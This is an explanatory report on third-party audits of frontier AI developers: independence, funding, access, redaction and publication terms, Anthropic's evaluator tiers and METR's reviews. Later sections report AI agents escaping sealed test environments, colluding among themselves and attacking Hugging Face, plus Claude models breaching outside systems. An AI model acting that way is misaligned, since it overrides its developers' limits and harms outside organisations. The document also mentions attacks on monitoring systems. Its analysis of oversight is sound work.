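# Independence and Contestability of Third-Party Audits of AI Systems

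## What is a third-party audit of an AI system, and what makes it independent and contestable?

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company that builds it (the developer), by an outside body that is neither the developer nor one of its customers. The audits that have drawn the most attention in recent years concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta.

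AI developers publish long documents about what their models can do and why they consider the danger acceptable. Readers can check little of this because the evidence is in training records, internal tests and unreleased models. Part of that evidence should stay secret, since a full account of how a model might help someone build a weapon would itself help people build one. An auditor examines the confidential material and tells everyone else what it supports. The public then has to rely on the auditor instead of relying only on the developer's word. How far it can do so depends on how independent the auditor is from the developer and whether anyone else can contest a finding that looks wrong.

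### Self-testing, internal audit and outside audit

Testing usually starts with the developer's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's association, describes two stages of testing, both done by internal teams. One assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the other assesses whether the protections against them work. Outsiders may confirm the results or add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide whether to involve them.

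Internal audit is a more formal arrangement, long familiar from banks and listed companies. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a unit that reports directly to the board and has, at least by design, unrestricted access to internal information. A company may hire an outside firm to do this work, but the firm still reports to the company's board. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the fullest attempt so far to define the field, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) do not regard internal audit alone as independent enough to give credible assurance. They do have some evidence that outsiders find problems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and identified safety flaws that the developers then fixed.

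### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can examine a model, its safeguards, the company's practices, a published claim, or an incident. A clean result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The most familiar audits test the model itself. In September 2026, for example, METR published a summary of the tests it ran on Claude Opus 5.5 before release. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves). Other audits test safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and access controls around a model. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes a three-week exercise in which one staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

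A company's practices include who may approve a release, how staff escalate a warning, and what the company does with models it has not released. Auditors have examined these practices the least. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 partly filled this gap. METR's *Why donate?* describes it as a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

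An auditor reviewing a published claim starts from the developer's argument and checks whether the evidence supports it. METR has repeatedly done this for sections of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how dangerous its systems are. Incident audits are the newest kind, and the best-known example is the investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

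### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as how often a model completes a hacking task. Verification confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit may therefore include many evaluations and verifications, but a single test of a model, however good, is not an audit in this sense.

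They add a condition for frontier AI: the auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. They concede that frontier AI auditing, under this full definition, did not yet exist when they wrote.

They insist that audits cover the whole organisation to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor's conclusion is correct for the thing examined but wrong for the company as a whole. For example, the flagship product may be well guarded while an internal variant with wider permissions is not. Or the developer may relax a filter the week after the test, so that the result no longer describes the system in use.

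### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far people can rely on an audit. Each higher level gives the auditor more time and access and leaves less to take on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | That the company's statements are largely true |
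| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
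| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections, with several independently selected teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks |

The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, where auditors go from looking mainly for mistakes to allowing for the possibility that the company is lying. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They count METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

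This is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and several of its authors work for bodies that would carry out such audits. The ordering is plausible, since auditors with more access should less often report no serious flaw when there is one. But nobody can yet compare how often this happens at each of the four levels, because two of them have not been put into practice.

### The main auditors

The field is small. Brundage and colleagues guess at a few hundred full-time staff across the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together. The names that recur are these:

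- METR tests agents, reviews risk reports and investigates incidents. It lives on donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and reported about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.
- Redwood Research, a nonprofit, works on ways to keep AI agents under control even if they are untrustworthy. One of its employees joined a METR employee in attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026.
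- Apollo Research looks mainly for deception by models. Brundage and colleagues list it among the nonprofits, with roughly 15 to 20 staff.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, assesses biological risks.
- Faculty is a British commercial company that sells AI services, so its income comes from clients.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public money.
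- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is its American counterpart. It also tests models before release, on a much smaller budget.

Brundage and colleagues describe the usual income of private evaluators as a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. The auditors also have ties to one another. METR names the UK institute among its funders, and both governments belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a ten-member group that issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July.

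### Five parts of independence

An auditor can depend on a developer for funding, appointment, access to evidence, choice of methods or permission to publish, and being independent in one of these respects does not make it independent in the others.

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not sufficient, because the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favorable finding. Organizations funded by donations also have to decide whose money to accept. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI is a research institute on AI auditing that Miles Brundage co-founded after working at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage discloses that it accepts gifts from non-executive employees of frontier AI companies, though no donor supplies most of its budget.

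Appointment concerns who picks the auditor and who can decide not to invite it back. Participation is mostly voluntary, so the developer usually makes both decisions, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now asks its signatories to obtain independent external evaluations. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal piloting and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or commitments on access.

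An auditor is more independent if it can gather evidence itself instead of relying on what the developer provides. Most outside evaluators get no more access to a model than an ordinary user has. Freedom of method means that the auditor decides what to measure and what counts as failure. AEF-1, the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum (an association that evaluators founded in December 2025), supports that freedom and also requires disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write the standard, calls it an early "bronze standard". Independence also depends on who controls what is published. If the developer can veto publication or redact the report (remove text before it appears) without limits, the public version of an accurate audit can be misleading. One partial remedy is to show the auditor the full text so that it can state publicly whether the redactions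 were reasonable, as METR has done for Anthropic.

METR shows that an auditor can be independent in some respects but not others. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and no funding from AI companies, so it is about as financially independent as a private auditor gets. But it cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, and it makes heavy use of free model access from the companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, gave that free access as one reason METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". In the Frontier Risk Report, this dependence extended to the evidence. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve what non-public evidence it used, according to METR's own account in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

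### Four questions about contestability

Whether a finding is contestable comes down to who may dispute it, on what evidence, before whom, and with what result.

The scheme proposed by Brundage and colleagues chiefly favours the developer. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions. The auditor records its objections, and disagreements the two cannot settle go to something like arbitration. This is fair to the company, but it guards mostly against false alarms, because a developer has no reason to challenge an audit that was too lenient. To catch problems the auditor missed, someone else must also have the right to contest the audit, whether another auditor, a regulator, an employee or a person the system could harm.

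Anyone challenging an audit finding needs the evidence, and confidentiality gets in the way. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by codename. Developers would be unlikely to grant access without such rules, but the rules also prevent an outside sceptic from checking the finding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor or an oversight body to reproduce it. They report that current evaluations often fall far short because they rely on private prompts and unrecorded settings.

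The objection must also reach someone with a duty to answer, because an auditor can ignore a critic's published essay. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Even with such a body, the outcome of an objection can range from a note of dissent in the file to a corrected report, a new audit or a delayed release.

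A finding can be open to challenge without being independent. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous the model could become after further training. It then invited outsiders, including METR, to criticise the work and showed them earlier drafts that the public did not see. METR later published its recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up. The assessment was not independent, because OpenAI chose the question, ran the experiments and decided which advice to take. Still, informed critics disputed it using evidence and received a public answer, although no outside body could have forced OpenAI to change anything.

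An audit can also be independent without being contestable. A government institute, for example, might be funded by taxes and free to choose its own methods. But if it reports that a model is safe and keeps the test data secret, a biologist who doubts the result has no data to reanalyse, and nobody is required to hear the objection. Governments rarely publish much about their tests of AI models. Brundage and colleagues single out the UK institute for its relative openness, but even it releases only limited information about its methods and findings.

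## Who commissions an AI audit, who pays, and who controls access and publication?

Most audits of frontier AI begin when a company invites an auditor to examine it. The two then sign a private agreement that largely determines what the auditor sees and what the public later reads. Outsiders seldom learn the terms, but they learned more than usual in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating over embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

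### The invitation and the contract

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts told Reuters in October 2026 raised concerns about the reviewers' independence. An uninvited auditor can test a model as a customer once it is on sale, but can't test the models a company keeps for its own use this way. METR, for one, has seldom tested models without an invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of which METR labels as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

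Publicly funded testers still need the developer's consent. In 2024 the American and British government institutes carried out their first joint test, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The institutes still reported that the model gave "answers that should have been prevented" under prompts designed to get around its safeguards. A tester that depends on consent can therefore be frank, but a company that disliked the result was free to decline the next test.

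Audit contracts tend to favour the developer. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, but the clause matters more in an audit, because the auditor's product is a public statement about things the company treats as confidential. An auditor that objects can negotiate or refuse the work, but if it refuses, there may be no audit. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now heads Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody states it explicitly.

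### Scope, access and testing

The agreement also shapes which questions the auditor asks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, its agreement covered AI research and development, so it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate that work at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building the model. METR stated that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model follows the goals and limits its developers intend. Someone who knew only that METR had tested the model before release could easily assume the test covered more than it did. An auditor that finds its scope too narrow can say so in the report, as METR did here, but it cannot widen the scope without the developer's consent.

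Access varies widely, even between one auditor and one company, so readers can infer little from METR's name on a report about how much METR saw. For the Opus 5.5 test, METR could query the model for 10 business days and ran five tasks. A month later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was based on a single internal document, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called it "relatively lightweight". Over the same months, other METR staff were studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They had about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models'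 raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make tests less rigorous and reduce confidence in the results. They also point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. An auditor who wants more access has no agreed minimum to cite. It can ask again, which sometimes works, as when OpenAI gave METR and Redwood a fuller set of transcripts of the Hugging Face attack after they pointed out gaps. If asking again fails, the auditor has to publish with a caveat or refuse to publish.

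Auditors have the most control over the testing itself. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" in its study of research speed. He also wrote that Anthropic had supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with its researchers. METR was free to interpret this material, but it had little way of producing most of it itself.

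### The draft, the redactions and the published text

The developer reads the auditor's draft, usually to correct factual errors and catch secrets, but its powers at this stage can go well beyond that. For Opus 5.5, METR wrote a first summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR could withhold its approval. The summary appeared in Anthropic's own system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a new model), and METR disclosed the whole procedure at the top of it.

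The formal terms for the October review were stricter. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes after its comments and altered none of their conclusions. That is some reassurance, but a reader cannot tell whether knowing about the veto made them write more cautiously. METR and Redwood have acknowledged a similar pressure elsewhere, telling readers of their Hugging Face report that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their decisions in drafting and redacting it.

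Redactions range from trivial to severe. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what was missing from the public version: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR made a similar declaration for all four companies in its Frontier Risk Report, with exceptions noted in the text. Such a declaration is the auditor's main defence at this stage. It lets readers know that something is missing, but they have to trust the auditor about whether it mattered.

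The last decision is when to publish. A finding in a system card comes out when the developer releases the model, too late for outsiders to argue that the release should wait. In October 2026, METR asked for a commitment to timely publication, among other terms that Reuters summarised.

### Who pays

The auditors described so far have three kinds of income, and each leaves a different tie to the developer.

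METR is funded by donations, and its main tie to AI developers is free access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided this access, which METR relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew it, METR would lose some of the tools it uses for its other work as well as an audit. METR says it will disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

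The government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on developers' money, but they still answer to governments that have their own plans for the industry. When the American institute published its 2024 test, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called the work a milestone in a mission to "fuel continued American innovation while preventing malicious use". These two aims are compatible most of the time, but they would conflict if a test result supported delaying an American company's model.

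In Faculty's case, the audited company pays. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture, the consulting group that bought Faculty earlier in the year, as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. The plan covers simulated attacks and tests of the models' alignment and safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the area over five years.

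Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. Accenture fails that test unless the joint group is insignificant, which seems unlikely given that the two companies chose to announce it. The concern is that a harsh report on Claude could hurt sales of a product that the auditor's parent company helps to sell.

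The arrangement also seems at odds with Anthropic's own criteria. Clubic reports that the company wants evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says direct payment is for the opening phase and that the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". None of this establishes that Faculty will be lenient. Research from older fields of auditing, discussed in a later section, is a better guide to how much payment matters than stated intentions.

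Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the field. It proposes that frontier companies pool their money in a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the first members and supplying the first capital. An auditor paid from this fund would depend less on any single company, but would still depend on the companies as a group. The Forum is also the companies' own association, so auditors' independence would depend heavily on who decided which of them received the money.

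Auditors can also have non-financial ties to the companies they audit. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. The objection has some force, since people who share a view of the main dangers may overlook the same things. It would be stronger with an example of METR treating Anthropic leniently, and METR's November findings, described below, suggest the opposite.

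### The pledges of September and the negotiations of October

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to embed evaluators in AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". It added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

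The evaluators' letter, published the same month, set out their minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. Besides the rule on commercial ties, the conditions included independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI and others also promised independent evaluation in a White House accord, which did not specify how it should be carried out.

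In private talks, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, particularly that an evaluator's staff might take what they learned to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened, according to one of the two sources.

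Anthropic and OpenAI each disputed part of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms until they had built a working relationship. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

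Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and anyone in such a negotiation has reasons to talk to the press, but the companies' replies confirm much of its account. Anthropic claimed a power of approval over newcomers, who would include most of the auditors it might invite in future. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, which doesn't rule out controlling many passages in them. The September pledges covered editorial control over findings, while the October dispute was largely about the evidence for those findings, so a company could keep its pledge and still keep most of the evidence from readers.

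### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic published the terms it had reached. It sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, which Reuters and Clubic describe as follows.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Redactions | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with the access Anthropic chooses to give | Only with Anthropic's approval | Covered by the power of approval | SecureBio |
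| Second | More information | Without approval | Anthropic can require them within narrow categories; the evaluator can challenge them in public | Nobody named in October |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Without approval | As in the second tier | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. It withholds customer data, communications with lawyers and the architecture of its models. It is cautious about sharing architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other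 projects, cannot see the six employees' work.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in categories the two agreed on beforehand. According to CNA, these cover areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text.

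METR's right to object publicly to redactions is an improvement on the terms of the October review, under which Anthropic could have stopped publication. But nobody has the job of ruling on METR's objections, and Anthropic can keep a passage hidden from the journalists and legislators who hear them. The right works through embarrassment, so it depends on an audience that is paying attention and an auditor willing to annoy its host. Anthropic also entered the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it.

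Partners in the first tier have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication once the review is done. It starts newer partners on such terms while it finds out whether they can keep information confidential and have the skills and resources for the work. This is a sensible precaution, but it also means that an auditor's freedom to publish depends on the company it is auditing, and a new auditor might reasonably conclude that a harsh first report would not help it gain that freedom. Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. These include its partnership with Faculty, the only evaluator it pays.

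OpenAI had said less publicly about its terms, which were known mainly from its September statement and its answers to Reuters. It had not described tiers like Anthropic's in enough detail for outsiders to compare the two. It had given outsiders access for specific jobs, including METR and Redwood's three-week attack on its monitoring system, which found several new vulnerabilities.

### What METR published next

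METR's first reports after 15 October came from work outside the new arrangement. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under older terms and said they expected different terms in future. On 5 November METR published two reports on how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them.

The November reports show how much of an auditor's evidence can be redacted even when it can publish its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and to say whether findings depended on the missing parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence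 METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

One important gap concerns what might slow AI development down if AI is speeding it up. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, says METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An outside economist who suspected that METR had overlooked one would have had no analysis to check.

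Still, a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, would not have chosen these conclusions. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's control over the evidence plainly did not let it dictate METR's conclusions, but it did make them hard for anyone else to test. McCandlish accepted this, writing that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work" and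 that he thought the trade-off was right.

It is unclear whether the third-tier terms would have produced a fuller report. If they allow only customer data, legal advice and architecture to be withheld, much of the missing evidence might have stayed in. But Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and "certain model architecture details" could be read broadly. The first report by the embedded team will be better evidence than the wording of the announcement.

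That report may concern Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models got out of test environments that should have been sealed and entered the systems of outside organisations. Tom's Guide reported that METR was investigating these incidents by October. METR's published method for such investigations involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. In November, the list of updates on METR's website included no report on the incidents, but this is only weak evidence that METR had not published one, because the list leaves out some of its reports, including the main one of 5 November. The November reports were separate from this investigation.

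### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this material from the public, and the best are unrelated to profit. The most obvious is the risk of misuse. Even Canada's AI safety institute, which argued for maximum transparency from evaluators, accepted what it called "selective disclosure". As the British institute, UK AISI, summarises the argument, evaluators should withhold sensitive details about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyber datasets and ways around a model's safeguards. Publication could also make a test less reliable, because a later model might be trained on the answers.

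McCandlish makes the same kind of argument about research speed. If METR is right that AI is accelerating AI development and that this is dangerous, then publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would give other companies "a roadmap" and increase the danger. Anyone who takes METR's warning seriously should give this argument some weight. But the same information is commercially valuable, as McCandlish himself said, and might also be embarrassing. An outsider who cannot see the text cannot tell which reason mattered most in a given redaction.

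Leaks are also a risk. Auditors hold secrets from several competitors at once, which makes them attractive targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Besides using codenames, METR makes a secret copy of its code for each evaluation, which only the people working on that evaluation can access. These precautions address part of the developers' fear, and they harm the public less than suppressing the report would.

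Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, arguing that a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, but it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners keep most of what they learn confidential, which fits Anthropic's case for redaction. But a regulator with legal powers over the bank chooses and employs them, and they can take an objection to the regulator if the bank ignores it. METR can only take such an objection to its readers.

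The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for particular details and weakest for the auditor's conclusions. A recipe for a pathogen should stay private, and perhaps so should a method that makes training much faster. It is harder to see why protecting trade secrets would require a developer's approval of a sentence saying that the risk is higher than the developer claims. But the information an auditor needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information that a company considers its crucial intellectual property, as a person familiar with the talks told Reuters, and no contract wording can remove that overlap.

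### Where the proposed rules conflict

Four documents now propose answers to these questions. The Frontier Model Forum published its technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum followed with its standard, AEF-1, to which METR contributed. The other two are the evaluators' letter of September 2026 and the terms METR proposed on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its tiers. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access.

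The Frontier Model Forum and the evaluators differ first over whether an audit should happen at all. The Forum treats outside assessment as an optional aid to a company's own testing, while the evaluators want broad access as a minimum condition. A company could follow the Forum's report fully without inviting any outsider to examine the system it was most worried about.

The evaluators' letter is stricter about money than AEF-1. The letter would rule out Accenture because of its publicly known partnership with Anthropic, while AEF-1's requirement to disclose conflicts would not. Both approaches have some merit, but a ban on other business with developers would exclude most large consulting and accounting firms, which have the staff to audit many developers at once, and leave the work to a few nonprofits and government institutes. A disclosure rule would keep the large firms available but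 leave readers to decide how much to discount their findings.

The rules on publication differ less than they appear to. METR asks that everyone know where the redactions are, rather than that redaction end, and Anthropic's second and third tiers allow this. The first tier does not meet the letter's call for independent control of findings, because the evaluator needs approval to publish. OpenAI's stated practice falls in between, since it lets an evaluator disclose that major redactions exist but leaves open who decides which ones count as major.

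Private interviews could be the most difficult issue in practice. METR wants to talk to employees without the company listening, because people are more candid about their employer in private. One measure Reuters heard about would have company staff observe the embedded teams as they work. If those observers also sat in on interviews, the interviews would no longer be private, and a measure that protects the developer's secrets would also shield it from candid accounts by its own staff.

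## What did outside investigators see of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each in a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents, but some got out. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. Hugging Face locked the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, not yet knowing that its agents were involved, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether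 its data had been affected. It found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face could see what the agents had done to its servers, but OpenAI held the record of what they had written, planned and told one another. Anyone outside OpenAI who wanted to know why the attack happened needed the company's permission to read that record.

### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

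OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. On 29 July it announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved, and that their work would inform OpenAI's own technical report. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI that day and started work on its premises in the evening. The plan was for two days there, but they spent six, over three visits. Their 91-page report of 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and the terms on which they worked.

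The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate in a significant way?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

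METR had already published a list of questions for such investigations, so readers can see roughly what the negotiation changed. The first six agreed questions closely match ones on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreed list omits three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack.

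OpenAI's added question was fair, and the answer was informative. The people who built ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the exercise demands, and an agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for ways to cheat. But training was excluded, and the only possible cause the agreement named was a test that others had designed. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily. Wijk and colleagues could report this remark but couldn't investigate it further.

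OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator control of an internal system and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had no mandate to check whether a model had gained such control before 26 June. They saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced that system and wiped the messages on it. Nearly everything else they read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice they covered about a week of the 18-day period.

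The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they could not rerun it under changed conditions to see what it would do. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied the data they asked for. Over the three visits, they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no fee, in line with METR's usual policy, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were too long for people to read in the time available.

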